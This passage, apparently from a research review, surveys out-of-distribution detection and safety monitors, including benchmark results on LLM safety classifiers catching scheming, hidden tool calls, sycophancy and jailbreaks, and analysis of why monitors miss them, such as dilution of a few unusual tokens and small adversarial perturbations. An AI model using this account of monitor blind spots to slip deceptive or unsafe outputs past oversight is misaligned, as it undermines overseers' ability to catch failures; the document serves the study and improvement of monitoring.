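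| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

With both detectors, average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7% including the familiar unsafe conversations, and from 31.3% to 39.2% over the seven unseen failures alone. The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. Adding perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both raised recall by at most 2.3 points at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and by 4 to 12 points at 2%.

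The improvement came almost entirely from failures that the classifier already caught fairly often. On the two kinds of tool deception and on insecure code, the highest figure for any method in the study was 14.7%. A language model prompted to grade each conversation against written principles reached that figure on hidden tool calls, but it averaged only 18.2% overall. An ensemble of five classifiers did no better than one because their outputs were highly correlated.

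Feng and colleagues also compared adding detectors with using a larger classifier. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both detectors averaged 36.7%, while a classifier about 20 times larger with no detectors averaged 36.0%. The small monitor was much better on scheming (43.3% against 24.8%) but worse on controlling responses and on familiar failures. The result did not hold for the Gemma family, where the smallest monitor with both detectors averaged 34.8% and the largest classifier alone averaged 40.4%.

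Another option is to train the classifier on more kinds of failure. When Feng and colleagues trained the Gemma 2 9B classifier on six of the seven failures and tested it on the remaining one, it caught 81.6% of scheming, 40.7% of hidden tool calls and 30.7% of missing tools, far more than any detector had added. But the two kinds of tool deception are similar, so training on one helps with the other. The researchers therefore also trained six classifiers on one extra failure each and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. The single broadly trained classifier did clearly better on scheming and hidden tool calls, even though the comparison favours the separate classifiers, since each may have its own 1% false alarm rate. It did no better on sycophancy, and it caught 61.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 70.0% for the narrow classifier with both detectors. Broader training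 and detectors therefore seem to help with different failures.

### Why a strange conversation can score as ordinary

Perplexity works best when many tokens are unusual. In one of the sycophantic test conversations, a user claims to have murdered 13 people and the assistant replies with a paragraph of admiration, in which many tokens have high surprisal. In a test of missing tools, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Very few tokens in that response are unusual, because the call looks much like any other tool call.

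If $k$ of a conversation's $N$ tokens each have $d$ more surprisal than normal, the conversation's average surprisal rises by $kd/N$. The detector can detect this rise only if it is large compared with the usual variation between safe conversations. Suppose the average surprisal of safe conversations follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A 1% false alarm rate then puts the threshold about 0.47 above the mean. Sixty flattering tokens in a conversation of 100, each with 1 unit of extra surprisal, raise the average by 0.6 and trigger an alarm. Five very strange tokens in a conversation of 400, each with 8 extra units, raise it by only 0.1, which is too little to trigger one.

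Adding perplexity to the sum reduced recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%, likely because conversations with these calls have ordinary perplexity, so other conversations moved above them in the ranking.

The Mahalanobis score can miss a strange conversation for another reason. Feng and colleagues computed it from the classifier's activations at the last token, which it uses to decide between safe and unsafe. This worked better than using the original model's activations before safety training, with an average recall of 44.8% against 39.4%. But like an image classifier, a safety classifier keeps mainly what helps it tell its labels apart. If no training example turns on whether a tool returned an error, two conversations that differ only in this respect may end up close together. (Li and colleagues make a general objection to feature-based detectors along these lines.)

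The activations of the largest Qwen2.5 classifier fit this explanation. When Feng and colleagues plotted them along their main directions of variation, in-distribution conversations fell mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses lay near the same line, although the classifier had never trained on them. Tool deception and insecure code lay further away, and they report that the Mahalanobis score gave the largest relative improvement there. In absolute terms, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

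### Harmless Swahili

The Swahili test shows that an alarm may have little to do with danger. The classifier alone flagged none of the 500 safe, translated conversations. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to only 10.9%, while adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. These extra Mahalanobis alarms meant only that the activations were far from the reference data. The 20 Swahili conversations that cut this share to 7.6% left average recall on unsafe conversations at 44.8%.

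The formula for Mahalanobis distance explains how 20 examples could have such an effect. Suppose Swahili shifts the activations by a distance $d$ in a direction where the reference data have variance $s^2$. The shift adds $d^2/s^2$ to the squared distance, which has no upper limit. Adding $n$ such conversations to $N$ others raises the variance in that direction to about $s^2+(n/N)d^2$, so the shift now adds

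$$\frac{d^2}{s^2+(n/N)\,d^2}<\frac{N}{n}.$$

With 40,000 reference conversations and 20 Swahili ones, this is less than 2,000 however large $d$ is. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so a Swahili conversation would no longer stand out much.

The same calculation applies to harmful conversations in Swahili. After the change, their language no longer raises an alarm, so the classifier has to recognise the harm in a language missing from its own training data. The benchmark contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it can't test whether the classifier does this.

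### Monitoring with safe examples only

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, argue that a monitor can work without examples of harm. Their method, T3, learns only from safe prompts, about 40,000 of them. It uses three existing embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings.

For each of its three embedding models, T3 computes four statistics about a new prompt. It draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's $k$ nearest neighbours in the reference data, and records whether any ball contains the new prompt and how many do. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other new prompts, and records whether that ball contains any reference prompts and what share of all reference prompts it contains.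 A simple density model or a one-class support vector machine then learns which combinations of the 12 numbers are usual for safe prompts. The design closely follows DoSE, and Morningstar worked on both.

Two of the four statistics depend on which other prompts arrive in the same batch. When one harmful prompt arrives among safe ones, its nearest neighbours in the batch are safe, and a ball around it large enough to reach them also contains roughly the usual share of reference prompts, so both statistics look normal. Detection may therefore be easier on a benchmark that scores many harmful prompts together than in a service where such prompts are rare.

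Ganguly and colleagues report the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful texts. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, T3's rate was 2.0%, compared with 51.7% for the best competing method, Google's Perspective API. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, T3's rate was 15.8% and the best competitor's was 66.5%. A plain Mahalanobis score on one of the embeddings had an AUROC of only 0.27 on AdvBench, so harmful instructions usually lay closer to the centre of the safe data than safe prompts did. Density models showed the same reversal with house numbers. But T3 is not reliable on every kind of attack. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, its false alarm rate was at least 58.5%, compared with 36.0% for a version of the Llama Guard classifier.

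T3 slows text generation only slightly. Checking every 20 tokens slowed generation by 1.5% on 500 prompts and 6% on 5,000, though the language model in that test was very small.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the safe and harmful texts came from different datasets. T3 was trained on English text, yet its AUROC stayed near 0.98 on toxic prompts in 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues take this to mean that harmful content leaves the same geometric trace in every language. But if the safe prompts in the comparison were also English, a detector that only separated English from other languages would score well too. A test with safe prompts in the same 14 languages, like the Swahili test in MOOD, would show whether T3 detects harmful content or just a change of language.

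One of their experiments did take both kinds of text from the same source, a dataset of human preferences. It treated the preferred response in each pair as safe and the rejected one as harmful. No method did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because many of the "safe" responses contained profanity and the two responses in a pair were often nearly identical. That is a fair explanation for this dataset, but it remains unclear how much of T3's success elsewhere came from recognising harm and how much from recognising a different dataset.

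### Keeping a few odd tokens visible

Detectors that average the embeddings of all a text's tokens have the same dilution problem as perplexity. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *AP-OOD* with two-token texts. Each normal text has one token embedded near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each abnormal text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average cannot separate them.

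Their remedy is attention pooling, a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens pointing in certain directions. For a direction $w$ and token embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_N$, the pooled value is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{N} a_s\,w^\top z_s,\qquad a_s=\frac{e^{\beta\,w^\top z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta\,w^\top z_r}}.$$

Suppose 99 tokens have $w^\top z_s=0$ and one odd token has 5. The ordinary average is 0.05. With $\beta=1$, the odd token gets about 60% of the weight, and the pooled value is about 3. AP-OOD learns many such directions from the reference texts. For each direction, it compares the pooled value of the text being tested with that of the reference data as a whole, then adds up the squared differences. With $\beta=0$, every token gets equal weight, and if there are as many directions as embedding dimensions, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis score.

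Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news articles. Earlier researchers had found that such a model often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted", so an alarm on unfamiliar articles would be useful. At a false alarm rate of 5%, AP-OOD missed 4.7% of OOD texts on average across four sources, compared with 27.8% for the best competing method and 39.7% for the Mahalanobis score on averaged embeddings. For articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, AP-OOD missed 12.9%, compared with 74.2% for the best competing method.

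The gain was much smaller for a model that translates English into French, where the average miss rate fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%. Hofmann and colleagues themselves doubt that we can learn much about detecting OOD texts in general from results on particular datasets, because most possible unusual inputs remain untested.

### Following features from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson built a detector to keep a specialised assistant within its subject. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activations as a few active features from a dictionary of about 16,000. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics. At each layer, the detector averages the features over all tokens, discards those that are common in any text, and keeps the ten strongest.

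The detector then counts how often feature $i$ at one layer and feature $j$ at the next occur together in the reference texts, and converts the counts into probabilities $p_\ell(j\mid i)$. Its score for layer $\ell$ is the average of $-\log p_\ell(j\mid i)$ over all pairs of active features, and the final score is the average over layers. This is surprisal again, computed on features at successive layers instead of successive tokens.

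In one test, the reference data were news articles on one of four topics, and the detector had to flag articles on the other three. With the smaller of two Gemma models, it reached AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. The baseline, which compares the probabilities that a general model and a copy fine-tuned on the topic give to the text, reached 0.73 to 0.82. When the OOD texts came from quite different collections, the baseline did better, with AUROCs of 0.99 or above against the detector's 0.92 to 0.99. The detector did worst on CLINC150, a dataset of requests to an assistant, sorted into 150 narrowly defined purposes, where its AUROC was 0.74. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that many of those purposes activate the same features, so their dictionary is too coarse to tell them apart.

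Shaheen and Mendelson also read the OOD articles with the lowest scores. When business news was the reference data, the technology articles that passed most easily were about company finances, such as a report of higher profits at Intel. When technology news was the reference data, the business articles that passed most easily were about software and phone networks. They also list feature pairs to explain these low scores, but they chose the pairs with the highest surprisal, which pushed the scores up, so the articles are better evidence of why the scores were low. A pass was evidence that an article resembled the reference data in subject, even though it came from a different source.

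None of these methods measures how well the deployed model predicted its input. Feng and colleagues computed perplexity with a separate model, and T3 uses three separate embedding models. AP-OOD and the sparse-autoencoder detector use activations from the model doing the task, but these activations show how the model represented an input after receiving it, and the tests did not compare them with what the model had predicted.

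MOOD gives some support to the claim of reliable output. It tests monitors on unsafe responses, which is close to Guérin and colleagues' recommendation to judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it discards. The monitor with both detectors flagged 70% of jailbreaks and 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so an alarm was strong evidence that a conversation was a jailbreak rather than an ordinary safe one. A pass was much weaker evidence of safety, and its value depends on how common each failure is. For deceptions involving missing tools, a pass had no value, because the monitor flagged only 0.7% of them, a smaller share than for safe conversations.

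## The case that detectors answer a different question

In MOOD, the Mahalanobis score missed nearly all the insecure code, perhaps because a safety classifier keeps little information that it didn't need for its training task. Li and colleagues argue that every detector built on an ordinary classifier has this weakness. For example, a network trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

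Feature methods, such as the Mahalanobis score, test whether an input's activations are unusual. Confidence methods, such as the maximum softmax probability, test whether the predicted label is uncertain. Neither tests whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data. Li and colleagues therefore think that better scoring formulas cannot remove the resulting errors.

### Activations that look familiar

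Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the activations overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. When activations overlap this much, no other score computed from them can do much better.

Li and colleagues tested how much of this happens in larger networks, using four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 categories). For each one, they trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the activations of both in-distribution and OOD images and is then tested on new images of both kinds. A real detector has no access to the OOD images in advance. Even with this advantage, the oracles could not clearly separate ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs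 from other categories. The researchers treat the remaining error as irreducible for any feature method.

That claim is slightly too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier. If OOD activations surrounded the reference activations, a distance score would separate them perfectly and the oracle would fail. The oracle's performance is a reasonable estimate of how well OOD inputs can be detected from the activations, but another detector could exceed it.

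The ordinary Mahalanobis score did worse than the oracle, largely because it gives weight to directions that do not help separate OOD inputs from reference inputs. Suppose activations vary independently in 512 directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 4 in one direction. A score that used only this direction would have an AUROC of about 0.995. The Mahalanobis score adds the squared deviations in all 512. For reference inputs, this sum averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32. The shift adds only 16, so the AUROC drops to about 0.64.

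When Li and colleagues used OOD images to choose how many directions to keep, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the OOD source. The directions that helped one classifier detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting pictures of textures and wildlife. An engineer who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will look like cannot make this choice.

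Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings, using measurements of how a network's activations change when parts of the network are switched off. A linear classifier trained on both kinds of data separated them with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to reference data closed the gap. The gap was small for office memos, where the plain Mahalanobis score reached 0.937 and the linear classifier 0.985. It was much larger for messages from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the linear classifier 0.882.

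Balachandran also shows that some apparent failures come from badly built tests. One detector scored 0.326 on memos, far worse than guessing, but both the network's training data and the detector's reference data contained memos, so it was correct to classify them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from both datasets, the same detector scored 0.911.

### Uncertainty about the label

Confidence methods depend on the same activations, so they fail wherever the activations of two sources coincide. They also have a problem of their own, because a network can be unsure how to label an ordinary image. Many ImageNet photographs, for instance, show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less confident on these photographs than on others from the same source. When all the in-distribution images showed several objects, confidence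 scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

The opposite error is high confidence on a new kind of input. Pictures of striped textures belong to none of the 1,000 categories, yet the networks assigned them confidence as high as for ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks and three OOD sources, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a false alarm rate of 5%. Three other confidence scores also missed more than 60% on average.

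The researchers repeated the test on text with BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It labelled new Multi-NLI pairs with 96.3% accuracy. Four confidence scores missed 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, which consists of image captions. For QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, the paper's text gives miss rates above 92%, but its table lists 83% to 88%.

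The SNLI result may be less alarming than it looks. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the shift between them is a covariate shift, and every SNLI pair has a correct answer that the model could give. If BART classifies the caption pairs well, an operator would want the detector to accept them.

### What the remedies changed

Li and colleagues added a feature score, the Mahalanobis score, to a confidence score, the maximum softmax probability. The combination improved detection on textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on wildlife or ImageNet-OOD. Combining the two kinds of score seems sensible if they fail on different inputs, but it cannot help when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs produce the same activations, because the network's confidence is computed from those activations.

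Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The engineer collects a set of outlier images and trains the classifier to give every label equal probability on them. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most new kinds of object, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on photographs of familiar objects that came from other collections or had added noise and blur, which the operator might have wanted the network to handle.

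Another proposal is to train several networks, or to estimate a whole distribution of plausible parameters $\theta$, and look for disagreement. The total uncertainty about a label $y$ then splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions, and $I(y;\theta)$ measures their disagreement. Suppose two networks receive a picture of an aeroplane, and one assigns probability 1 to "cat" while the other assigns probability 1 to "dog". Their averaged prediction is split evenly and has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from disagreement. If both assign probability 1 to "dog", the disagreement is zero and the detector accepts the picture.

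Li and colleagues object that disagreement among plausible parameter settings shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data, only one setting would remain plausible and the disagreement would vanish for every input, although OOD inputs would still exist. When they fitted a Bayesian final layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added training data and approached that of a single fixed model. The argument is most convincing for a simple layer like this one. A large network may fit the same data in many ways that still disagree on other inputs, so its disagreement need not vanish.

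The most direct remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues consider an extra class the most natural solution when its examples represent the OOD inputs that will arrive, but often unrealistic because nobody knows what those inputs will be.

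### Large-scale pretraining

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that networks now learn from far more than the reference data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took image networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection than ImageNet-1K, and trained them further on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with about 0.85 for the best earlier method. The researchers tried the task by eye and estimated human performance at 0.96.

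In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) skipped the further training and fitted detectors to the activations of unmodified image and language models, using unlabelled reference data. They reached 0.943 on the same CIFAR task. They also compared a single Gaussian with a more elaborate detector based on a diffusion model. With weaker models, which detector did better depended on the dataset. With larger versions of DINOv3 (an image model) and Qwen3 (a language model), both did well and the difference between them became negligible.

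These large improvements weaken the claim that the approach is hopeless. They also support part of the original argument, which concerned classifiers trained only to tell the reference classes apart. A pretrained network has learned many other distinctions, which may include the one the detector needs. ImageNet-21k contains aeroplanes, cats and ships, so the network had already seen the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10, although they were outside its final set of labels. Li and colleagues saw a related effect when they compared 54 networks. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21k, and networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were much better at detecting it, with almost no change in accuracy.

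Fort and colleagues raised their AUROC further, to 0.987, by training a small classifier with one example image from each OOD class, and to 0.995 with ten from each. This version of the "anything else" label succeeded under the condition that Li and colleagues set, which was that the examples come from the same source as the test data.

Scale alone has not closed the gap between detectors and the oracle. The softmax miss rate on ImageNet-OOD fell from 83% for the smallest network that Li and colleagues tested to 56% for the largest, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on 142 million images. But the largest network's oracle error was still above 5%, and the best of six detectors did worse than the oracle at every size.

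Pretraining helps some detection scores more than others. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared networks of similar accuracy with and without broad pretraining. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.907 with pretraining and 0.837 without, while the maximum softmax probability averaged 0.821 in both cases. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that a network's accuracy was an unreliable guide to how well detectors worked on it.

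### Catching wrong outputs instead

Guérin and colleagues make a different objection, which would apply even to a detector that identified the source of every input. Operators mainly need to catch wrong outputs. For a network $f$ and a correct answer $\Omega(x)$, they define the model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}.$$

An ideal monitor would raise an alarm on all and only the inputs outside this set. Guérin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike the reference distribution, the scope has a clear boundary and depends on the network, so two networks trained on the same data need different monitors.

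They tested how far a perfect OOD detector would fall short of the ideal monitor. They paired three reference datasets with nine OOD sets each and used two network architectures, for 54 combinations. Because they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a detector that always identified the source correctly. In the 18 combinations with new kinds of object, its median recall for the network's errors was below 93%, and the errors it missed were all on in-distribution images. With changed conditions or deliberately manipulated images, it missed more errors and rejected many correct outputs.

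The 93% is inflated because these benchmarks contain so many OOD images. When OOD inputs are rare, most errors occur on in-distribution ones. Suppose a classifier has 93.7% accuracy on 10,000 in-distribution images, so it makes 630 errors. If it also receives 10,000 images of new objects, it misclassifies all of them, and a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If it receives only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or about 14%.

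Guérin and colleagues then ranked six real monitors on all 54 combinations, once by how well they found OOD images and once by how well they found errors, and the rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the activations of training images and raises an alarm when new activations fall outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding OOD images. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold that gave the best results on the test images, which an operator could not know in advance. *TrustLoRA* (2025) cites similar evidence from other researchers, who found that popular OOD methods made it harder to detect misclassified images from the ordinary test set.

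This proposal mostly changes how researchers test monitors. Nobody knows the correct answer while a system is in use, so a monitor still has to infer errors from unusual activations or low confidence. The main change to the method itself is to fit the monitor only on training images that the network classifies correctly. That raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with precision unchanged at 68%.

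### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, tried both ideas on their runway-finding network. They used the OOD detector based on brightness and similar properties, a box monitor fitted to the network's correct detections, and a third monitor that checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended limits for landing. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

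| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among images that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| OOD detector | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope monitor | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The monitors caught largely different errors, and together they caught about half. But a pass from the OOD detector was almost no evidence that the output was right, and a pass from all three was only slightly better evidence.

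Corrupted images gave a different result. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images, and the OOD detector rejected all of them, while the model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. Because that monitor relies on the network's own values, the noise can disturb it too. A monitor designed to find errors can therefore find fewer of them than an OOD detector does. In heavy fog, the OOD detector caught nearly all the errors but also rejected correct outputs on 66.6% of images.

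Whether that is a fault depends on what the operator wants the network to handle. The 2023 paper *ImageNet-OOD* tested seven detectors at thresholds that rejected 75% of images from new categories. All seven also discarded far more correctly classified images when conditions had changed than when conditions had not. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) replies that some changes in conditions do make a prediction unreliable, so a detector should reject the affected images. It accepts that no universal boundary separates those changes from harmless ones.

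### Redefining in-distribution

One way to reconcile the two goals is to change what "in-distribution" means. Yang and colleagues mention an alternative definition, in which OOD inputs are those a model cannot, or should not, generalise to. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a proposal by Averly and Chao that sorts inputs by whether the model predicts them correctly.

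Seleznova and colleagues also redefine the task in *GradPCA*. They point out that no detector is best against every possible OOD source, and instead aim to find the support of the reference distribution, the set of inputs where its density is above zero. They justify this by saying that an input is effectively in-distribution only if the model can classify it correctly.

However, the support and the model's scope are different sets. A Gaussian's density is above zero everywhere, so no input would be OOD under this definition. Networks also make mistakes inside the support. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise notes that training data often contain inputs outside the model's scope.

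Defining in-distribution inputs as those the model handles correctly avoids this mismatch, but it gives up the claim that they share a source with the training data. It also makes "in-distribution inputs get correct outputs" true by definition, so the operator still needs evidence that the model correctly handles the inputs the detector passes. The experiments in *GradPCA* mostly test instead whether the detector can tell one dataset from another.

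The detector itself uses gradients, which describe how the network's output would change if each parameter changed slightly. In a well-trained classifier, inputs of the same class tend to have similar gradients. GradPCA averages the gradients for each class and finds the few directions that these averages span. For a new input with gradient $g(x)$, measured from the overall average, the score is the share of its length that lies in those directions:

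$$s(x)=\frac{\lVert P\,g(x)\rVert}{\lVert g(x)\rVert},$$

where $P$ projects onto them. A value near 1 is normal and a low value raises an alarm. With a pretrained network and CIFAR-100 as the reference data, the average AUROC was 0.940 over six OOD sources. A related method reached 0.954.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove a guarantee for detectors of this type. If all reference inputs fall within certain directions, an input that clearly points outside them must lie outside the support. The guarantee can certify some alarms, but it cannot certify that a passing input is in-distribution, because an OOD input can point in the same directions as the reference data. If the reference inputs fill every available direction, the theorem identifies no OOD inputs.

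## The case for narrow guarantees that can be proved

The theorem behind GradPCA can certify some of the detector's alarms, but it can't certify that an input the detector passes is in-distribution. Researchers have proved other guarantees by keeping each one narrow. One limits false alarms, another limits a network's confidence near a known OOD image, and a third limits a model's average error on a batch of deployment data.

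### A limit on false alarms

Conformal inference turns any score into a test with a known false alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study its use for OOD detection. The engineer fits a score $S$ to one set of reference data, then uses it to score a separate calibration set of $n$ reference inputs $X_1,\dots,X_n$. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

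$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: S(X_i)\ge S(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where the symbol # means "the number of". A small value means that few calibration inputs looked as abnormal as $x$. The detector raises an alarm if $p(x)\le\alpha$. If $x$ comes from the reference distribution, the probability of an alarm is then at most $\alpha$.

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and $\alpha$ is 5%. If there are no ties, the score of a new in-distribution input is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. An alarm requires $p(x)\le 50/1000$, which means that at most 49 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. The new score must therefore be among the top 50, which has a probability of 5%. Ties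 can only make alarms rarer.

Nothing in this argument concerns the quality of the score. A detector that ignores the input and returns a random number also has a false alarm rate of 5%, and it misses 95% of OOD inputs. The bound covers in-distribution inputs only, so it gives a pass very little weight. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{in-distribution}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{OOD}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{in-distribution})}{P(\text{OOD})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{in-distribution})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{OOD})}.$$

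The guarantee makes the numerator of the last fraction at least 0.95, but the denominator, the miss rate, could be as high as 1. If the odds were 99 to 1 that an input was in-distribution, a pass might lower them to 94 to 1. A better conclusion requires an upper limit on the miss rate, but impossibility theorems rule out a useful one that holds for every OOD source.

Exchangeability can also fail without anyone noticing. If an engineer takes 999 calibration frames from ten landings, a frame from an eleventh landing is not exchangeable with them, because frames from the same landing resemble each other. The guarantee also doesn't cover harmless inputs from a new source, such as the safe Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues' monitor flagged. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal p-values to computer-generated designs, mentions extensions to covariate shift. These give more weight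 to the kinds of calibration examples that have become more common, so the engineer has to know or estimate how the mix has changed.

### One calibration set, many inputs

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, but a company usually has only one. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the rate across calibration sets when the scores have no ties. With 999 calibration scores and a 5% level, it is a Beta(50, 950) distribution, which has a mean of 5%. The rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and above 5% for nearly half.

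The researchers therefore raise the p-values so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the false alarm rate obtained with the engineer's own calibration set stays within the stated level at every threshold. This makes alarms rarer. In one example with 1,000 calibration scores, a p-value of 0.025 rises to about 0.038.

An operator who tests thousands of inputs may care more about what share of the alarms are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the flagged inputs are in-distribution if the in-distribution inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data.

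This guarantee about alarms can require a large calibration set. With 999 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 0.001. If the operator tests 10,000 inputs and accepts 10% false discoveries, the procedure can flag $k$ inputs only if the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.00001k$, so it flags either at least 100 inputs or none. A single strange input among ordinary ones would therefore usually go unflagged, however extreme its score.

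Pooling evidence across a batch, as the typicality test does, requires more care. Fisher's method combines many p-values into one test of whether every input in a batch is in-distribution. It assumes the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more abnormal. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between any two p-values is only $1/(n+2)$, but its effect accumulates. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5% when both sets are large. They also derive a correction that restores the intended rate.

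### A limit on confidence near a known input

An attacker can get an OOD image past a detector by altering it slightly. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with outlier exposure, that had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. The classifier became overconfident when the researchers changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This change is hard to see because it is at most about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

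Testing a detector against known attacks cannot exclude a better attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead computed a number $B(x)$ for each OOD image $x$ such that

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_k\; p(y=k\mid x')\le B(x),$$

where $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single pixel value. The limit holds for every altered image $x'$ within the radius $\epsilon$. For the chimpanzee, their own classifier's confidence stays below 22.7% at a radius of 0.01. Complete uncertainty between ten classes would be 10%.

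The method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the interval from $\epsilon$ below it to $\epsilon$ above it and calculates the resulting interval for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes $2a-3b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its highest value is $2(0.6)-3(0.1)=0.9$ and its lowest is $2(0.4)-3(0.3)=-0.1$. At the last layer, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound on how far any label's number $z_k$ can exceed another's. If no $z_k$ can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence in a ten-class problem is at most $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or about 23%.

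The intervals are always valid but can be much too wide, because the method treats the extremes of different neurons as if they could always occur together. If two neurons both copy $a$ and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width accumulates with depth, so the method works best on shallow networks, and the researchers had to train the network to keep its limits low on a large collection of outlier images.

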